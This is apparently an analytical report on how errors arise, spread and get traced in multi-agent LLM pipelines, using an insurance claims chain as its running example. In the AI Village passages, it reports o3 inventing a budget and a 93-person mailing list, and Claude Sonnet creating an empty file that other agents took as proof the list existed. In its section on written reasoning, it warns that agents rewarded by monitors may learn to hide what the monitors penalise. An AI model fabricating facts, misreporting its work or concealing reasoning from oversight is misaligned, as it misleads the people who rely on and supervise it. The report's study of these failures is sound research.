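The figures for identifying the agent at fault make the models look more capable than they are. On the 1,140 long runs, always naming the role most often at fault in each source would have scored 40.3 percent. Chen and colleagues also gave the models the correct answer to each task. Without it, accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30.3 to 26.1 percent. An insurer with a disputed claim may not know the correct sum to give the model.

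One of the long runs shows why the search is hard. An agent planning a trip read a nightly room price as the total for two nights. Later planning and checking missed the error, and a correction to the food and activity budget didn't fix it. Anyone reading backwards from the final plan has to pick out the one step that introduced the wrong price from the many that contain it.

People also find this hard. When pairs of annotators labelled the same long run independently, they chose the same step in only 40.3 percent of cases, and in 38.1 percent their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had experts settle the disagreements and discarded runs that stayed ambiguous. Still, some of the model answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of the trace.

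Definitions of which agent is responsible for a failure also differ. Suppose an extraction agent misreads an invoice and a checking agent misses the error. Under the definition used by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, the extraction agent is responsible, because its error came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would choose the checking agent, because the run was still recoverable until that agent missed the error. An insurer deciding which agent to repair could reasonably want both answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that tools should return a set of plausible causes, with reasons for each.

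A tool that must attribute a failure to one step will pick one even when no single correction would have prevented the failure. When several errors jointly caused a failure, *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. This is a sensible rule for choosing what to fix first, but a manager who sees only the chosen step could easily mistake it for the whole cause.

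Some scores are near-perfect, but Xu and Gao show why to distrust them. They studied part of Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers planted one error in each successful run and kept the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, but planting the error can leave accidental clues. In one system, the written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was correct 99.7 percent of the time.

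Models trained on that system's labels scored at least 99.7 percent, but they lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training had scored between 56 and 59 percent, and the two that Xu and Gao retested with the added reasoning lost at most 9 points. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns of another shortcut, guessing from where errors usually occur, and therefore reports only the improvement over such a guess. A company that buys an attribution tool should ask whether the errors used to test it were planted.

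A tool that finds the right step in a third of cases can still give the claims manager a place to start reading. But all of these tests begin with a run that someone already knows has failed, and on an ordinary day nobody has told the manager which of the 2,000 claims to investigate. *MASIF* (2026) is closer to the insurer's situation because it looks at smaller errors in successful runs as well as failed ones.

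### Whether the written reasoning is the real reason

Many agents write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and the trace may include it. The claims manager might find a line that gives the damaged part's age as the reason for deducting $250. Reid and colleagues caution that a model's written plan can differ from the strategy it actually follows. The agent may have arrived at $250 for some other reason and included wear because it usually accompanies a deduction.

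They still consider written reasoning one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. The model uses the text as a scratchpad, and on some tasks it can't find the solution unless certain content appears there. The automated judges in the study by Xu and Gao also relied heavily on the reasoning, and their accuracy on the step fell by 42 to 46 points when the researchers removed it from the traces. The errors in that test were planted and the reasoning contained clues to them, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary failures.

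The manager could test the explanation by having the insurer rerun the assessment several times with a newer part on the invoice. If the deduction stays at $250, wear was probably not the reason.

Written reasoning may also become less useful. Reid and colleagues warn that training models to perform well as agents could push their reasoning towards forms that are efficient but unreadable to people. Monitoring can make this worse if developers reward agents for reasoning that passes inspection, because the agents may learn to hide what the monitor penalises. The report advises keeping the monitor's scores out of the training signal.

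### What developers disclose

Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public artefacts to examine what an outsider can learn about the controls around agents. The artefacts were 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each one clearly described certain functions of the harness.

Forty artefacts clearly showed tool mediation, meaning the tools and systems through which an agent acts, and 37 clearly showed monitoring or traces. Only six clearly showed checkpoint placement, which meant describing a pause or review before a consequential action. Four clearly described a validator independent of the agent it checked, and two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action's effects, which did not include simply retrying a task. Only one clearly described contestability, a way for a person to challenge an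 action and get a review or remedy, and it concerned AI design in general rather than a working agent system.

Most of the other artefacts covered these subjects in part. For checkpoints, independent validation and recovery, between 36 and 40 artefacts were coded "partial", often because they mentioned human review or rollback without explaining when it happened or what it covered.

The audit covers only public documents. A company may have good checkpoints that it has never described, and a research paper about tool use has little reason to discuss appeals. Shi and DiFranzo also chose artefacts with plenty of technical detail, and one person did the main coding, without a completed check by a second coder. The results are therefore poor evidence that agents lack these controls. They do suggest that an insurer choosing an agent framework will learn from the public documents how the framework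 logs actions, but will have to ask how people can stop or reverse them.

A trace inside the insurer is of little use to the customer. Shi and DiFranzo observe that people affected by an agent's action may have no access to its log, and may not even have a reference number to use when asking about it.

### The cost of keeping everything

Srikumar and Nguyen argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) that complete logging is impractical for large deployments. Their example is a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, retrieve credit histories and flag compliance risks. They claim that storing and processing logs of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would cost too much.

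They give no figure for storage, which may not be the main obstacle. Suppose an agent run in the claims chain has 20 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens to the context. Storing the complete input at every step takes 420,000 tokens, about ten times as much as the new text alone. At four bytes per token, 10,000 runs a day would produce roughly 17 gigabytes daily, which most insurers could afford to store.

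Having a person or another model examine all that text costs more. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which check model outputs for policy violations and at first raised the cost of running the model by more than 20 percent. Anthropic reduced this to about 1 percent by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. This works if the light check can recognise a suspicious case, but a letter with the wrong wear deduction may look normal.

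Srikumar and Nguyen recommend keeping more detail for high-stakes deployments and less for the rest. They also point to network security, where companies may log only one packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate can reveal trends, but the insurer would keep the traces of only two claims a day, and almost certainly not the one that a customer disputes. It would do better to keep basic fields for every claim and complete inputs for the risky ones. The inputs are worth storing because accuracy on the step fell from 30 to 19 percent when Chen and colleagues removed them from the traces.

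Complete traces also contain medical reports, bank details and employees' messages. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can become surveillance without helping anyone get an error corrected. They propose limiting who can access the logs and how long they are kept, and giving each audience a separate view of the same record. A customer could then see the steps that affected the payment, and a developer could debug the extraction agent without reading the medical reports.

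### Where the record stops

Suppose the insurer buys its extraction agent from a supplier. The insurer has a record of the documents it sent and the amounts it received, but the supplier holds the prompts, the model version, the failed attempts and any sub-agents' work. When Chen and colleagues removed both the inputs and the information about the system from their traces, accuracy fell from 66 to 54 percent in identifying the agent and from 30 to 17 percent in identifying the step. The insurer would lose this information for only one of its five agents, but the others rely on that agent's figures.

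The gateway proposed by Mishra and Sharad would log the call to the supplier, but not what the supplier's agent did next. The supplier would need a compatible gateway to record those steps, and would have to share its records. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a common trace format that lists the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. This would make records easier to combine, but Reid and colleagues point out that companies can attach different meanings to the same field. A supplier might mark an invoice "verified" because the file opened correctly, while the insurer takes the word to mean that someone checked the amount.

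Records can also be split between companies when there is no formal supplier. An agent working through an employee's browser may use the employee's stored logins to access several companies' systems. Shi and DiFranzo note that one system may allow an action to be undone after the action has already led another system to send a message. To reconstruct the events, someone would need an identifier that both systems recorded.

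The insurer has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. It can require the supplier to keep the inputs, model version and sub-agent records for every claim, and to hand them over on request. If it waits until a customer disputes a payment, the supplier may refuse, or may already have deleted the logs.

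## How an error travels down the chain past automated checks

Good records help the claims manager only when someone already doubts a payment. To stop wrong payments before the letters go out, the insurer needs to check every claim, and at 2,000 claims a day software will have to do most of the checking. How many errors get through depends less on the number of checks than on whether the checks fail on the same claims as the agents.

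### The compounding model

Suppose each stage of a chain handles a claim correctly with probability p, the stages err independently, and no stage repairs an earlier mistake. A chain of n stages then gets the claim right with probability pⁿ, because every stage has to succeed. Five stages at 98 percent give 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent, and twenty stages at 99 percent give 81.8 percent. In the claims chain, 90.4 percent means about 192 wrong claims a day, even though each agent would score 98 percent if tested alone.

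*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for task length. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing a run without a mistake falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a run has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, that rises to about 693. An improvement that would be hard to notice in a test of single steps therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer.

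If a checker at the end catches 70 percent of the faulty claims and someone corrects every claim it catches, the share of claims that are faulty falls from 9.6 percent to 2.9 percent. A second checker with the same catch rate may reduce that share a great deal or not at all.

| Checks after the five stages | Claims still wrong | Wrong claims per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 192 |
| One checker | 2.9% | 58 |
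| A second checker whose misses are independent of the first's | 0.9% | 17 |
| A second checker that misses 60% of what the first missed | 1.7% | 35 |
| A second checker that misses the same cases as the first | 2.9% | 58 |

These percentages are invented for illustration. In all three versions, the second checker catches 70 percent of faulty claims when tested alone, so the insurer can't tell whether it adds anything to the first without looking at which claims both checkers miss.

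The table also leaves out false alarms. A checker that flagged 5 percent of the correct claims would add about 90 claims a day to the 135 it rightly stopped, and somebody would have to review all 225 or so.

### How well the assumptions hold

Assuming that the stages err independently gives close to the worst case for the chain itself. If each of the five stages errs on 2 percent of claims and no two err on the same claim, 10 percent of claims contain an error, slightly more than the formula's 9.6 percent. If all five fail on the same claims, perhaps because a few customers send barely legible documents, only 2 percent contain an error. For a pair of checkers, independence is an optimistic assumption, because every claim that both miss goes out to a customer.

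The error rate may also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of that group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models that reason before they answer were largely immune to it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. The models in this experiment read their own mistakes in one long conversation, so the results may have little bearing on a chain in which each agent starts with a fresh context.

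*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. In one experiment it describes, agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it went off course and rarely recovered. If the insurer's agents failed this way, it would have many good days and an occasional terrible one, a pattern that an average error rate would not show.

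The formula also counts every error as equally serious. A misspelt garage name and a payment ten times too large both make a claim wrong, but only the overpayment costs the insurer money. If one error in four affected the amount paid, the five stages would produce about 50 wrong payments a day instead of 192.

Repairing errors matters more. Let h be the chance that a stage spoils a correct claim, and r the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If a share w of claims is wrong before a stage, the share afterwards is w(1 − r) + (1 − w)h. With h at 2 percent and no repair, 9.6 percent of claims are wrong after five stages. If every stage repairs half the errors it receives, the share after five stages is 3.7 percent. It never rises above h/(h + r), or 3.8 percent, however many stages the insurer adds.

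Newer models also make fewer errors per step. *The Horizon Gap* reports that the length of tasks leading models can complete at a fixed success rate has grown roughly exponentially, but cautions against treating the trend as a law. In the compounding formula, doubling that length means roughly halving the error rate per step. If each stage were right 99.8 percent of the time, the claims chain would produce about 20 wrong claims a day before any check.

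### How much later agents repair

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak directly measured whether later agents in a chain repair earlier mistakes. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions from three tests: LogiQA (logic), PythonIO (programming) and AGIEval (questions from public exams). Because every stage gives an answer, Barrak could see whether a later stage corrected a mistake or introduced one.

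In each cell below, the number before the arrow is the planner's error rate, and the number after it is the finished chain's.

| Planner, executor, critic | LogiQA | PythonIO | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in all three roles | 28.6% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 11.0% | 40.5% → 22.8% |
| Claude in all three roles | 22.0% → 20.5% | 3.9% → 2.4% | 13.4% → 10.3% |
| Gemini in all three roles | 15.2% → 14.8% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 7.4% → 6.5% |
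| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 28.6% → 19.4% | 11.0% → 0.8% | 40.5% → 9.1% |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 15.2% → 16.3% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 7.4% → 7.6% |

The planner's rates are averages over all the chains that each model began, so small differences mean little. The averaging may also partly explain the large drop for the all-GPT-4o chain on AGIEval. Apart from that drop, the two later stages changed little when one model filled all three roles. Stronger models placed after a weak planner removed most of its errors on two of the three tests, while weaker models placed after a strong planner removed none.

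Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors, which seems too pessimistic for chains that mix different models. Barrak reports repair rates between 1.3 and 10 percent, but these appear to be shares of all questions, including those the previous agent had answered correctly. If they were shares of the wrong answers only, the chain of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini could hardly have cut its errors on PythonIO from 11.0 to 0.8 percent.

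The study's most striking claim is that structured handoffs raised the all-Claude chain's accuracy on PythonIO by 36 points. In other combinations, the change ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 33. But Claude answered 46.5 percent of the PythonIO questions wrongly when it worked alone and only 3.9 percent as planner, even though the planner sees only the question and answers before any handoff. Much of the 36-point gain therefore probably came from a better prompt or answer format, which makes the result weak evidence for structured handoffs.

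A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is also unusually easy to correct, because every agent can still see the question. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a financial report where the later agents can't see the original material. One agent states Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The next agent uses that figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3 percent, and a third writes that the company faced "significant cost headwinds". The reviewer at the end has no source documents, so it can check only whether the report is consistent with itself. Because the report is consistent, the reviewer approves the analysis as well reasoned.

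In the paper's tests, GPT-4o detected 72.0 percent of errors at the first stage but only 50.9 percent at the fourth. Without any check, 60.7 percent of the errors survived to the end of the chain. A check on the finished report reduced this to 58.4 percent. The paper concludes that designers should stop errors from spreading instead of detecting them at the end. That may be right, but the result depends heavily on the reviewer having no sources, which designers can easily provide.

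*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) states the principle in its title. In the claims chain, the assessment agent can correct a wrong total if it has the invoice and can add up the items, but not if it receives only the total.

Noticing an error and fixing it are also separate abilities. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) counts an error as detected when an agent changes the answer it received, and measures separately whether the new answer is right. The repair rate is the probability that an agent changes a wrong answer multiplied by the probability that its new answer is right. An agent that changes 70 percent of the wrong answers it receives, but gets only half of those changes right, repairs 35 percent. In the paper's tests, fewer than 2 percent of all changes replaced a correct answer. A second automated check therefore seldom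 did harm in those tests, though in the insurer's case it could replace one wrong sum with another.

### Whether a coordinator contains errors

The claims chain passes work in a line, but many systems send it through an orchestrator, which could check each result before using it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared designs with and without an orchestrator. The study covered up to nine models and six sets of tasks, from web research to software repair, in 260 combinations with equal computing budgets. One design used a single agent. In the other four, several agents either worked separately and had their outputs joined without comparison, reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or reported to an orchestrator while also communicating directly with each other.

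The paper reports that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator limited this to 4.4 times. A reader could easily take this to mean that separate agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. In fact, the figures are estimates, derived from the number of tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The paper puts the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Its average success rates suggest an even smaller effect:

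| Design | Average success | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Debate among equals | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator with direct exchanges | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The amplification figure also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the designs. But designs in which agents cross-checked one another made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4 percent fewer in financial analysis, where the outputs were structured numbers.

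The type of task mattered far more. Using several agents improved results by up to 80.8 percent in financial analysis, which divides into parallel questions, but worsened them by 39 to 70 percent in planning tasks where each step depends on the last. The claims chain also works with numbers, but its steps depend on one another, so the gains in financial analysis may well not apply to it. Also, none of the designs was a fixed line of five agents, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

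*From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread fastest through a central hub or among highly connected agents, which seems to contradict the case for an orchestrator. The paper models the spread of errors like an infection. An error starts to multiply when β × ρ(A) > δ, where β is the rate at which an agent passes an error to a neighbour, δ is the rate at which agents recover, and ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents send messages to which.

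If one orchestrator exchanges messages with four sub-agents, ρ(A) is 2. In a line where messages only move forward, ρ(A) is 0 because nothing an agent sends comes back to it. An error in the claims chain can still travel from intake to letter, but it can't return to an earlier agent and compound. An orchestrator can catch a wrong figure before anyone uses it, or send it to all four sub-agents at once. The outcome presumably depends on whether the orchestrator checks what it passes on, which may explain why the two papers disagree.

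### Models that share mistakes

A language model that checks another company's model can miss errors because it may make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced 33 percent. On another set, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random choice. Reid and colleagues attribute the 60 percent figure to more than 350 models, but it comes only from the set with 71 models.

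The 60 percent is how often two models gave the same answer on questions that both got wrong, so it isn't the share of errors that a checker would miss. Suppose the checker works out its own answer and raises an alarm if it disagrees with the agent. It misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If the checker is wrong on half the questions that the agent got wrong, it misses 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, of the agent's errors. If it is wrong on 80 percent of them, it misses 48 percent. If its errors were independent of the agent's and it was wrong on one question in ten, it would miss about 3 percent. An insurer would need to know how often the checker fails on the claims that its own agents get wrong, and it can't get that figure from a leaderboard.

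Models from the same company were more likely to share mistakes, and so were more accurate models, even after controlling for company, size and architecture. Better models should make fewer errors, but a second good model may catch a smaller share of them. If the chain produced 20 wrong claims a day and the checker's catch rate fell from 70 to 40 percent, 12 would still get through. That is far fewer than the 58 in the earlier example, though the checker would contribute less to keeping the number low.

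Voting among many models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that a model had given.

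In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models answered incorrectly on only 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and they all chose the same wrong answer on just one of those. The models are old, but the finding suggests that disagreement between models is worth recording. An insurer that discards the minority answer after each vote loses a hint about which claims to check more closely.

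### Agents that talk each other into an error

Agents can also come to share a mistake by reading one another's messages. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines a single handoff in which the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct the sender. In some cases the receiver cites the correct evidence in its written reasoning but still adopts the sender's wrong conclusion. An assessment agent could likewise quote the $500 excess from the policy but use the $50 that the lookup agent reported. Giving an agent the sources, as the Boeing example would suggest, therefore does not guarantee that it will follow them.

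Groups of agents can reach a false consensus, agreeing on a wrong answer because they share the same flaws or defer to one another. Reid and colleagues trace the deference to training that rewards models for being agreeable with users. In a group, the same tendency draws a model towards the apparent majority view, and each agent that gives in makes the majority look larger. Reid and colleagues cite one study that found substantial conformity in a range of leading models, and another in which an agent's confidence in its first answer was strongly related to whether it later conformed. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* treats it as an open question whether the same mechanism operates in single handoffs and group discussions.

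Suppose the insurer has three assessment agents discuss each large claim and then vote. If the second and third agents see the first one's figure, a unanimous vote may contain little more information than the first answer. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the other answers until each agent has given its own, and varying the speaking order. They also suggest adding an agent that argues against the majority, asking agents to reconsider their positions, and shortening the discussion so that the repeated majority answer takes up less of the context. Hiding the answers seems the most dependable, since an agent can't defer to a figure it hasn't seen, but it doesn't correct mistakes the agents shared before the discussion.

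The usual tests of conformity measure how readily an agent switches to a wrong answer but, as Reid and colleagues point out, not how hard the agent is to correct afterwards.

### Language models as judges

One common automated check is a judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this kind of check by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This overrating was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked them down whenever they were right and it was wrong.

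If the insurer's judge is stronger than its agents, the dashboard will probably show too few errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model against verified answers. For the claims chain, this means having experienced assessors rework a sample of claims and using the results to correct the judge's reported error rate.

Judges raise false alarms too, sometimes against the agent that found the problem. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), three agents prepare a travel plan, and the researchers give the booking agent the wrong destination and airport code. An agent that reports this mistake has to mention the wrong airport. The judge counted such reports as hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. An insurer that used a judge like this to tune its agents could teach them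 not to report one another's mistakes.

A more careful instruction may prevent this. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), a benchmark of how errors spread, instructs its judge to ignore wrong answers that an output quotes only to reject. But that judge also receives the reference answer and supporting material, which the agents don't. The insurer's judge has no reference answer for this morning's claims, so a judge that does well in a benchmark may do considerably worse on real claims.

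### Checks that fail differently

MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, has a separate category for failed verification. The simplest response is to choose a checker that is unlikely to repeat the agents' mistakes. The obvious way to do this is to mix models, which worked well in Barrak's study when the later models were stronger. *The Horizon Gap* describes an experiment in which three different monitors outperformed three copies of the same monitor by a factor of 2.4, using the same amount of computing. The survey also describes a formal argument that agents with different roles may act almost identically, because what they learned in training outweighs the short prompt that assigns the role. Telling the same model to be a sceptical auditor may therefore change its tone more than its judgement.

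Mixing models can also make results worse. In a small trial by Kim, Gu and colleagues on web research, mixed groups under an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups of only the strong model. Mixed groups that debated as equals scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. A weak model differs from a strong one partly because it makes more errors, and that difference does not help it catch them.

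Variety among the agents also does not stop a false belief from spreading once it has entered the shared files. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Claude Sonnet, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

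Fixed rules would at least have detected that the file was empty. A rule is ordinary software that tests an output against a condition, so it isn't prone to a model's misconceptions or to accepting another agent's conclusion without testing it. In the claims chain, a rule could confirm that $1,900 − $500 − $250 is $1,150. Other rules could compare the payment with the policy limit, and the excess with the one in the policy database. Reid and colleagues recommend checking format and range at every handoff. Rules need little enough computing power to run on all 2,000 claims, but they can't judge whether the deduction for wear is fair.

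Ordinary software can also replace an agent. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider whether a fixed workflow would be enough before using an agent. If a database query that never erred handled policy lookup, the compounding formula would have four uncertain stages instead of five, and the share of wrong claims before any check would fall from 9.6 to 7.8 percent.

The most promising check for the remaining judgements is to compare the result with the original task. Reid and colleagues observe that agents often lose track of the overall objective, and propose comparing the final output with the user's original request as well as testing whether each agent did its part. For an insurance claim, the checker would receive the customer's form, the invoice and the policy, and work out the payment before seeing the chain's figure. It would have the sources that the reviewer of the Boeing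 report lacked, and no earlier answer to defer to. The insurer would pay for much of the work twice, so it might do this only for large or unusual claims.

Checks near the start of the chain are probably worth the money too, because *The Hallucination Snowball* found that errors were easier to detect before other agents had built on them. *The Horizon Gap* describes a hospital-style arrangement in which agents pass difficult cases up through several tiers. The lower tiers absorbed up to 24 percent of individual agents' errors, and removing those tiers reduced safety more than any other change tested.

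Even a separate checker with all the documents can repeat a mistake caused by the documents themselves. If a smudge on a garage's invoice makes $1,900 look like $1,400, the extraction agent and the checker may both read $1,400. The total will still pass every rule if the line items are smudged too and appear to add up to $1,400. Someone would then have to call the garage to find the error.

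## When agents fail together without a faulty step

Some errors have a definite source, such as a smudged invoice. But one claim about chains of agents is that they fail because of how the agents interact, not because any one of them made a bad decision. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, makes a weaker claim, that engineers often can't trace a failure to a single component or decision point. If the stronger claim is right, checking each handoff for a wrong value will miss most of the important problems.

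### How MAST sorts failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence and presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five open-source agent frameworks. Each expert spent more than 20 hours noting what went wrong, without a prepared list of failures. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 of the traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

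This produced 14 failure modes in three categories. OpenAI's o1 model then applied them to a full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. In a comparison with the human experts, o1 found 77 percent of the failures they had marked, and 83 percent of its labels were correct.

| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
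| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several.

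In one system, a supervising agent directed other agents that each operated one app. The phone agent knew the username format the login required but didn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and kept trying to log in until the task failed. Either agent could have prevented the failure with one message.

The mode "not recognising when to stop" also has a two-agent example. The agents were working on a maths problem about the ribbon needed for gift bows, but the problem left out the amounts. One agent correctly replied that nobody could solve it without more information. The other told it to continue. The first agent explained again that information was missing and received the same instruction, so the conversation went on after the right answer had appeared.

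### How much of it is interaction

At face value, these shares contradict the strong claim. Inter-agent misalignment accounts for about a third of the failures, and system design accounts for more. System design also had the larger share in an earlier version of MAST, at 41.8 percent compared with 36.9 percent for inter-agent misalignment, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

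But the categories don't separate interaction failures from other failures. The largest inter-agent mode, acting against one's own reasoning, is by definition something a single agent does. Without it, the category falls to about 19 percent. The ribbon problem counts as a design failure, although it took two agents to keep the conversation going. If all failures of the ribbon problem's mode moved to the inter-agent category, interaction would lead with 44.8 percent and design would have 31.8, so the ranking depends on how that one mode is classified.

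The mix of failure modes also depends on the systems studied. In 400 of the runs, which used two open models, design modes made up half of the labels and inter-agent modes 26 percent. When the AG2 framework ran GPT-4o on competition mathematics, inter-agent modes made up 39 percent, slightly more than design modes. An insurer can't assume that its own chain would match the average of such different systems.

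"System design" also does not mean a single bad decision by one agent. Cemri and colleagues compared ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks that simulate software companies, using GPT-4o and the same programming tasks for both. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer design and inter-agent failures but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Since the model was the same, the difference presumably came from how each framework organised the work.

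The researchers also tried reorganising ChatDev. Better role descriptions raised its success rate on 32 programming tasks from 25 to 34.4 percent. With a loop that ended only when the agent acting as chief technology officer judged the reviews satisfactory, the rate was 40.6 percent. This is weak evidence, since the two versions completed only three and five more tasks than the original. In a maths system running GPT-4, a new division of roles made no statistically significant difference. The results suggest that the organisation of a chain can matter even when the model stays the same, but they don't show that individual decisions are unimportant.

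### What newer models change

The models in MAST are old. Most runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 200 used CodeLlama-7b, a small model that repeated steps in nearly every run. Better models may have eliminated some of these failures but not others, which would change every share in the table.

There seems to be no full replication of MAST with current models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents running Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and found that repeating steps was still the most common failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. The paper's category shares match those of MAST exactly, so they probably come from MAST.

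*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) provides the most current evidence, from more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private documents, so the results don't update the MAST shares. But many of the tasks were cooperative, and the agents still failed to work together. Whether one agent contacted another depended mostly on whether the task named the documents the other held. One agent working on an antitrust case said that an expert's report was "not provided", although an agent it had never contacted had it.

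The researchers found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against its source. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the others accepted this and no agent tried again. These failures do start with an identifiable mistake, but the agents don't correct it as they interact.

The MAST team has since questioned whether any fixed list of failures can be enough. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, used software to derive a separate list from each system's traces. They compared the lists for six fields by dividing the number of failure types that two lists shared by the number of different types across both. The average was 0.14, about the score for two lists of twelve with three types in common. The original MAST list was still useful. In one coding test, feedback based on it led to a success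 rate of 68 percent, compared with 70 percent for the tailored list. An insurer could start with MAST, but would need to read its own traces to find failures specific to claims.

All these lists are also limited to what happens within individual runs. If an effect builds up over weeks, each run may look normal and receive no label. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a collective effect that fitted no single MAST mode even within one run, when agents seeking consensus became anchored to a midpoint.

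### Four days spent looking for a list

The AI Village, the public experiment whose agents searched for a nonexistent contact list, shows what can happen over a longer period. In 2025 its agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. They ran for two hours a day, each with its own computer and memory, and shared a group chat that visitors could join. *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* is the organisers' own account.

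OpenAI's o3 was responsible for finding a venue and began by inventing a budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500, which was over the invented budget. Later, o3 invented the mailing list of 93 people. When Sonnet was told to look up the list, it took this as an instruction to create one, and made an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" after the title of the story.

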